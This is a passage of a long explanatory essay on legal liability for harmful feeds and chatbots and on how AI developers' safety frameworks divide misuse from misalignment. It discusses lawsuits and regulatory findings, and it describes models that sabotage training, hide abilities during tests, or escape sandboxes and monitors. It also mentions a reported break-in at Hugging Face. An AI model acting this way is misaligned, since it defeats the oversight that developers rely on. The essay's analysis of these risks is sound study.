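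But a user needed only a photograph and a short sentence for Grok to generate the image. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that the company chose to remove safeguards or never build them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, the company was at least indifferent to the victims. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Knowingly profiting from harm to the victims would count as deliberate targeting by the company too, but so far this is only a suspicion.

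Regulators haven't had to settle that question. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images broke Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). He investigated whether the companies had obtained "valid consent" to use people's personal information in this way (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*, 2026), and a company can fail to obtain consent without intending any harm.

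Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duty to protect people from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It had also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X, and X then changed its systems. The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualized images after users said the subjects had not consented.

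Safeguards on Grok can't solve the whole problem, because many other tools make such images. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. For most of these 50 people, they found only traces, such as old search results or links to an image generator. Eight, all women, appeared in images that were still online. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

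### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places special obligations on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including risks to children, elections and mental health. They must consider both intentional manipulation, for example by fake accounts, and the design of their own recommendation software. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine platforms that fail to comply up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whether or not they meant any harm.

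Two preliminary findings against Meta in 2026 apply the same articles of the Digital Services Act to both kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns criminals who advertise scams on Facebook and Instagram, some of them with AI-made videos of public figures. The proposed remedies target the criminals and include verifying advertisers and sharing warnings with banks. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026) concerns Meta's own product. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

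The Commission had made a similar finding about TikTok's design in February, which TikTok called "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta contestable. These findings are all preliminary, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them.

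The DSA also leaves the first risk assessment to the company, which can define a risk in a way that excludes its own product. X's first three annual reports didn't assess Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that X mostly treats these images as made elsewhere and brought to its platform. The Commission is still investigating X over Grok.

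On 6 November the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches a few videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. This resembles the case of the imaginary video app. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's software treats repeated viewing as "positive signs of interest". Each video may comply with TikTok's rules, in which case a moderator who checked them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

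TikTok has "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos that could do harm through repetition, but its 2025 risk report doesn't say how much repetition the models allow. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the report supports its "Medium" rating for the remaining risk partly with figures on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. Those figures measure how well TikTok polices its users. To find out whether dispersion works, TikTok would have to count how often and for how long its own software keeps showing someone videos on the same harmful theme.

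## What have courts decided about feeds and chatbots accused of causing harm?

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so Americans who blame a feed or a chatbot for an injury generally have to sue. For almost 30 years, most suits against online platforms failed early because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. In 2026, two juries and a judge ruled against social media companies over harm to young users, and the companies are fighting those decisions. Courts have decided much less about chatbots.

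### Hosting what other people write

Section 230 forbids courts to treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an online service that removed offensive posts from its message boards. The judge held that this screening made Prodigy a publisher, which exposed it to liability for a libel it had missed. A service that screened nothing would have been safer, and Section 230 removed that legal disadvantage for services that screen posts.

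Section 230's protection doesn't depend on what the website knows. In 1995, someone posted fake ads on AOL, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number, for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and asked AOL to remove the ads. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked his negligence claim even if AOL had responded too slowly to his complaints. Nobody identified the person who had deliberately targeted Zeran, and AOL, which was at worst indifferent, owed him no damages.

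A company is still responsible for content that it creates or helps create. Much of the recent litigation is therefore about whether a recommendation or a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own content.

### Whose speech is a recommendation?

The Supreme Court considered recommendation software in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) but decided the case without relying on Section 230. An Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Alassaf's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist attack. They argued that the companies knew the group used their sites and that their software recommended its videos to people likely to be interested.

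The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The software matched any content with any user who seemed likely to want it, and the justices held that this "agnostic" treatment was not knowing help. Setting *w* at zero therefore worked as a defence, much as treating illegal pharmacies like any other customers helped FedEx. But *Taamneh* offers much less protection against a claim that a company designed its product carelessly, because that claim, unlike the family's, doesn't require proof of knowing assistance.

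A year later, a federal appeals court took a different view of recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's software had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", and she died imitating it. The court held that TikTok's selection of the video was the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't protect the company from liability for it. The judges suggested the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. They allowed her mother's suit to continue without deciding whether TikTok was at fault.

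Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston. *Anderson* also creates a problem for plaintiffs, because if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it. The *Anderson* court took this idea from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described some content curation as protected expression but left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

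*Anderson* is right that choosing a video for a child is something TikTok does, but it is less convincing in calling that choice speech, since software that maximizes viewing time expresses no opinion about the video. The plaintiffs who won in 2026 mostly avoided the speech question by challenging how the products work.

### Two trials and five findings

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. New Mexico sued Meta for misleading the public about children's safety and creating a public nuisance. The table shows what the plaintiffs had to prove about Meta's state of mind for each finding.

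| Finding | State of mind required | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury: negligent design | None, only a lack of reasonable care | $3 million, with 70 per cent of the responsibility on Meta |
| Los Angeles jury: failure to warn | Meta knew of the danger, or reasonably should have known | Included in the $3 million |
| Los Angeles jury: punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud | $3 million, of which $2.1 million is against Meta |
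| New Mexico jury: unfair practices | Wilful violation | $375 million |
| New Mexico judge: public nuisance | Knowledge under the state's statute, but not under common law | $567 million |

Google, which owns YouTube, is liable for the rest of the Los Angeles award. TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. before the trial.

### Infinite scroll in Los Angeles

Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to other people's posts, which Section 230 covers. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), because there was evidence that the feature itself had harmed K.G.M., and a company isn't immune just because the harm would not have happened without somebody's posts. Kuhl also rejected Meta's First Amendment argument. She didn't think features such as infinite scroll resembled an editor's choices, because they affect how people use a platform whatever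 they are watching.

Judge Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In June 2026 she upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

This distinction would only partly help the teenagers using the imaginary video app. They could sue over autoplay keeping them awake, but it would be harder to sue over the software repeatedly choosing clips about dieting, because that harm depends on what the clips contain. Under *Anderson*, the claim about the choice of clips would be the easier one to bring, so a teenager's best argument may depend on which court hears her case.

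The jury's findings are also easy to misreport. Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026) says the jurors found that the companies "knowingly designed dangerous products". But on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors answered yes to whether Meta knew, or should "reasonably have known", of the danger. That answer would fit the video company both in January, when it had failed to look, and in June, when it had the figures.

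The punitive award is better evidence of what the jurors thought Meta knew. They found malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard of proof than for the other questions. In California, malice covers both intent to hurt someone and despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company can't consciously disregard a danger it hasn't noticed, so the jurors probably thought both companies knew of the danger. According to the Associated Press, the jury found that the companies had hooked young users "without concern for their well being" (Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*), a description close to the definition of indifferent optimization.

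The jury split 10–2 on the negligence questions, according to the Daily Journal, and that margin is enough for a verdict in a California civil case. Meta and YouTube appealed in July 2026 (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Hollingsworth counts more than 10,000 similar personal injury cases. At $6 million each they would cost $60 billion, but plaintiffs' lawyers try to get their strongest cases heard first, so the average claim is probably worth far less.

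### New Mexico's polluting factory

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience (WTOP, 2026). The exploitation finding comes closer to deliberate targeting than anything in the Los Angeles verdict, because it describes a company profiting from its users' weaknesses.

The jurors counted 37,500 violations for each of the two claims and imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, MLex reports. They had to estimate how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. The $375 million is therefore based on how many children Meta misled, and the state didn't have to show that each of them became ill.

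Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop its emissions but can't close it or make it pay for unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and sexual exploitation and psychological harm to children as the pollution.

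On Quinn's account of using people, a feed that profits from teenagers' attention is worse than a smoky factory. Judge Biedscheid didn't need to conclude that, because a factory owner has to stop a nuisance even if he wishes the neighbours well.

Some of the evidence concerned deliberate predators whom an indifferent system had helped. Instagram's software recommended accounts similar to those a user already followed, whatever the interest, so it recommended more children to users who followed children. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80 per cent of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the feature that suggests people a user may know.

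Biedscheid also relied on Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, who estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that research hasn't definitively established that social media causes such problems, but Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive. Ward's estimate deserves some caution because it rests largely on a 2023 survey. He adjusted for other factors in the data, but the estimate may still partly reflect unhappy teenagers using social media more. It also covers all social media, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram.

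Biedscheid held that other companies' contributions to the harm didn't excuse Meta, and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He rejected the state's proposal for a 15-year programme because it would have covered harms that don't exist yet. PBS reports that he also limited New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and that Meta plans to appeal.

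Later in August, Meta and a group of states agreed to settle another child safety case for $17 billion, according to California officials (Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). This may be the largest payment in any of these cases, at about 18 times what the Los Angeles and New Mexico decisions would cost Meta together. The settlement shows how seriously Meta took the risk of losing, but it sets no precedent about feeds because no court decided the case.

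### Chatbots write their own answers

A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because its own software writes the answers. The first big test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app was defective and its makers negligent.

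In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The judge dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Hollingsworth reports that the parties have since agreed in principle to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a verdict on whether the design was defective.

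A German court has gone further and treated Google's AI-generated summaries as Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The summaries, called AI Overviews, appear above search results and had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction, as Vetrugno recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

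Google argued that users could check the answers. The court replied that each summary was a self-contained statement, and that if the publishers couldn't sue Google they might have nobody to sue, since no other website had made the false statement (Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). German law doesn't require proof of fault for this kind of injunction, so it didn't matter that nobody at Google had wanted to defame a publisher. Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International, a security association.

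Schneier (2026) supports this approach in *AI and Liability*, arguing that a company that hired people to write summaries would be responsible for their mistakes. He calculates that Google produces about 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, assuming five trillion searches a year and a 10 per cent error rate. This figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would be far more errors than Google could correct one complaint at a time.

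### From reckless to intentional

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened ChatGPT's rules on suicide in the year before he died. OpenAI had earlier instructed ChatGPT to refuse such conversations, but later instructed it to continue them. Time magazine reported that the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

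The family alleges that OpenAI intentionally removed a safeguard to keep people using the product, but not that anyone there wanted Adam to die. By the removal test, OpenAI would still be indifferent, because a version of ChatGPT that kept him talking without harming him would have served it just as well. But if the family can prove that OpenAI knew the safeguard's purpose and removed it to increase use, the company would be like a video company that tested a safer feed and went back to the old one. That would be strong evidence of conscious disregard, which is enough for punitive damages in California.

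OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 reply, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed his "misuse" of the product. In AI safety, "misuse" usually means using a system to hurt others, but OpenAI applied the word to the person who died, whose age and distress the safeguards were supposed to address.

The state suits rely more on what OpenAI said about its product. Eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No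 court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

New Mexico's verdict shows why a state might prefer to accuse a company of lying about safety. The state can win penalties without proving what caused each death.

### When the user commits the crime

A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 attack in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

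The gunman targeted people deliberately, while OpenAI is accused of carelessness. American courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime relieves a careless company of liability to the victim. An important exception applies when the company was careless because it failed to guard against the risk of such a crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the locks broken in a building with frequent burglaries may still be liable when a tenant is burgled.

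OpenAI's ignorance of this gunman's plans is a good defense against a claim that it should have called the police about him. American law usually imposes a duty to protect others from a dangerous person only on those with a special relationship, such as a therapist and patient. Not knowing his plans is a weaker defense against a claim about the chatbot's design, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to plan violence, even if it can't identify them, and can train its chatbot not to encourage them.

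The plaintiff would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. If the gunman would have done the same without them, OpenAI would not have caused the deaths, even if it was careless. K.G.M. had to prove something similar, but she could testify about her own habits, whereas this plaintiff has to show what influenced the gunman.

### Does research turn into evidence?

A company's research on its own product may become the best evidence against it. In New Mexico, witnesses described an internal Meta report that had called features such as autoplay "addictive-like" as early as 2018. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. The state's nuisance statute covers "knowingly" maintaining something harmful, so it can apply to a company that built a product innocently but kept it running after its researchers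 reported the danger.

In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect this to make AI companies less honest. AI executives have warned the public about their own technology for years, and a lawyer could read those warnings to a jury. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", they write, and company lawyers will try to tone it down. They also give the opposing argument that frequent warnings and efforts to protect users show that a company took care. Meta's lawyer argued similarly in the states' trial that much of the case consisted of criticizing Meta's attempts to improve (Fortune (2026)).

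The worry is justified mainly for punitive damages. If the Los Angeles jury had thought that Meta didn't know of the danger but should have, Meta would have owed $2.1 million. The finding of malice doubled that amount. So a company that plans to change nothing saves money by not looking. But a company has to find a danger before it can fix it, and fixing it may let the company avoid the whole award.

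A warning also has to reach the people at risk. K.G.M.'s mother first heard about the dangers from a television programme, and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. Meta published reports on how often users broke its rules, but Biedscheid found them inadequate. Users had to go through several menus to reach them, and an expert testified that they measured what Meta could detect rather than how much harm there was. A chief executive's essay about the dangers of AI is also a weak warning, because a parent wouldn't learn from it that a chatbot may discuss suicide with her son. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that the company knew about that particular danger.

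If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence in an American court, because otherwise shops might leave their steps broken. Legislators could extend that protection to companies' safety research, but New Mexico would then have lost much of its evidence about what Meta knew. A narrower rule could protect research only if the company acted on it within, say, six months.

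## How do AI safety frameworks separate misuse from misalignment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they state what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The leading frameworks distinguish misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, from misalignment, in which the model pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users didn't want. These frameworks are generally more specific about misuse.

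### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divide the risks like this:

| Company | Misuse | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access | Separate threshold |
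| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking | Mostly "Research Categories" without thresholds | Separate thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation | Stealth and awareness of its own situation | Grouped with misalignment |

Anthropic's first misuse threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen what goes into and comes out of such models, and pays outsiders to look for ways past them. A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. None of the thresholds is specifically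 about hacking, although Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on a model's role and access as well as its abilities. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. For example, a model that helps to train its successor could tamper with the training. Anthropic's main commitment is to describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in a public report every three to six months. The threshold also covers a model that somebody deliberately directed towards sabotage, so even this category isn't purely about misalignment.

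OpenAI's framework sets two levels of model capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. A model that reaches High for biological weapons requires safeguards against misuse. A model that reaches High for hacking also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might get out of its sandbox or past its monitors.

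OpenAI studies most of the other abilities that matter for misalignment, such as a model's ability to hide skills during a test or copy itself to other computers, without setting thresholds for them. It sets thresholds for a risk only if the risk meets five conditions, including that OpenAI can measure it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an AI safety forum, calls the framework's ideas for safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objects that only the hacking category triggers those safeguards.

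Most of Google DeepMind's misuse levels are "critical", meaning that a model that reaches one could cause severe harm without safeguards. The level for stealth and situational awareness is only "tracked", meaning that the potential harm is significant but less than severe. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, while a model at a tracked level gets only a risk assessment.

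Google DeepMind also has different rules for accepting the two risks. When it decides whether to release a model that criminals could misuse, it may consider whether they could get the same help from a rival's model. Its release rules for misalignment don't include that comparison. This makes sense because a criminal can switch to another company's model, but a misaligned model is no safer just because another company has one too. The misalignment rules also cover high-risk use inside the company, where there may be no outside user who could misuse the model.

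Automated AI research doesn't fit well under either misuse or misalignment. Anthropic treats it as a threshold because it could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Anthropic's definition includes doubling the rate of progress, so if a year's progress would normally be equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, the threshold would be a year's progress equivalent to having about 81 times as much. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point be able to show that outside users, thieves and malicious employees "up to and including the company's CEO" couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models wouldn't cause one by themselves.

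### Why misuse gets the more specific rules

A company can test its safeguards against misuse by paying skilled people to attack them. Misalignment is harder to test for, because the model may recognize the test and behave better than it would otherwise. The company therefore has to argue from indirect evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument in eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Four other claims support it, but each is only that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if it doesn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If their failures are independent, all four would miss it one time in 625. If the same trick causes every failure, all four would miss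 it one time in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be better at acting covertly, and more aware of being tested, than it believes.

This difficulty explains why the misalignment rules are vaguer, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is reasonable for setting thresholds but a poor guide to where the danger is greatest, because a model that hides its abilities well is both harder to measure and more dangerous.

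### How the division has changed since 2023

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities didn't require stronger safeguards at the level it had first set, and reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It added a threshold for the ability to do AI research instead, and later tied its main requirement on misalignment to that threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to produce a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

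In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Later that month it rewrote the policy and gave misalignment its own threshold. But the new policy dropped Anthropic's promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

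Google DeepMind has rearranged its risk categories three times. Its first framework, from May 2024, listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). The February 2025 version divided the risks into misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. In September 2025 Google DeepMind made misuse, AI research and misalignment separate types, and in April 2026 it merged AI research and misalignment (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

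OpenAI's 2023 framework had a single category for a model's autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI kept thresholds for self-improvement and moved the rest to research. It also dropped persuasion, a decision that the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* strongly criticizes. But OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

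OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. At that level, the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and let some work on Astra continue under new controls.

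OpenAI also admitted that before the break-in at Hugging Face it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on the training runs it considered riskiest, and hadn't monitored every run in which models could use tools. The framework had warned in 2025 that a model might bypass its sandbox, but it required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and a test isn't obviously a deployment. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for its more capable models. This monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

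Since then, OpenAI has relied less on thresholds for particular abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release, and addresses misuse and misalignment together at the last stage. The change is probably an improvement, because a company always knows when it is about to start a training run but may not know that a model has crossed a threshold.

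In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still separates the two risks by what reduces them. He writes that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully it trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's internal workings, and whether it is willing to withhold the model. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on release keeps new models away from criminals, but it does less to reduce the risk of misalignment because Anthropic expects in its policy that this danger will arise first from models used inside AI companies.

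### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do at least one of three things:

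- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The first description mostly covers misuse and the third covers misalignment, but both require the same scale of harm. A cyberattack counts whether a criminal ordered it or the model began it unprompted. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit the second and third descriptions, though nobody has reported harm anywhere near that scale.

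The comparison with human crimes again raises the problem of applying states of mind to software. New York's RAISE Act had the same problem. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered autonomous conduct that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

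SB 53 also makes vague frameworks more attractive. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and it is much easier to prove that a company switched off a promised classifier than that it failed to "describe" a risk properly. A company that is specific about misuse and vague about misalignment therefore takes on more legal risk over misuse.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers have to assess all four and explain when they would consider each acceptable, so misalignment formally has the same status as misuse. But they set the thresholds themselves, and can be as vague about loss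 of control as in their own frameworks. The AI Act defines the "systemic" risks that the code covers by their reach and their effects on, for example, public health and safety, so a risk can qualify even if nobody intends it.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts write with the support of about 30 governments, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but sets no rules. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. In the report, "systemic" has a narrower meaning than in EU law and refers to effects on society such as lost jobs.

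### Harm without malice or malfunction

That third group resembles what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called structural risk in 2019. They argued that people who look only for misuse and accidents will miss how a technology changes everyone's situation, for example by creating new trade-offs between private gain and public harm. A commenter quotes the passage under Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk.

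Suppose AI lets one country track another's missile submarines. The first country has no plan to attack, and its software works perfectly. But the second country fears losing its missiles and prepares to launch them at the first warning, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. Neither better safeguards against terrorists nor a better-aligned model would reduce that risk.

None of the three company frameworks has a threshold for this kind of risk, though structural pressure affects what the companies promise. Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. Anthropic says it dropped its unconditional promise because of competition. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

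Whether Anthropic is right that stopping would make things worse depends on how its rivals respond. If five companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk is about 4.9 per cent. If one stops and the others don't change, it falls to about 3.9 per cent. Stopping raises the combined risk only if the other four each increase their own risk by more than about a quarter, to above 1.25 per cent. That is possible, but Anthropic doesn't try to show it in its policy.

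### Is "accident" the wrong word?

Krueger objects to sorting AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse because "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the result. He writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident" and argues that developers who cause a disaster should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop, the crash is an accident and he is at fault. The official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident also assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wants to keep some way of saying that the people who switched on a disastrous AI didn't want the disaster. He says newcomers tend to assume that anyone who warns of human extinction means that a villain will use AI to cause it, even after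 he has told them repeatedly that he means something else.

Rob Bensinger, another participant, opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". He argued that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else, and that people would argue about developers' psychology instead of examining the AI. He also counts it as an accident if a would-be dictator loses control of his AI, because what the dictator wanted no longer affects the outcome.

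Byrnes and Bensinger are right that engineers need the distinction, because making an AI refuse a dictator's orders is a different job from making it follow anyone's orders reliably. Krueger is right that the distinction doesn't determine who is to blame. "Misalignment", the companies' usual word, is better than "accident" for both purposes, because it describes the model's behaviour without implying that its developer took care. Krueger prefers "structural", but Rohin Shah pointed out that this sounds as if no particular person or organization did anything wrong, and Krueger conceded that this was a good point.

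### Bob's business

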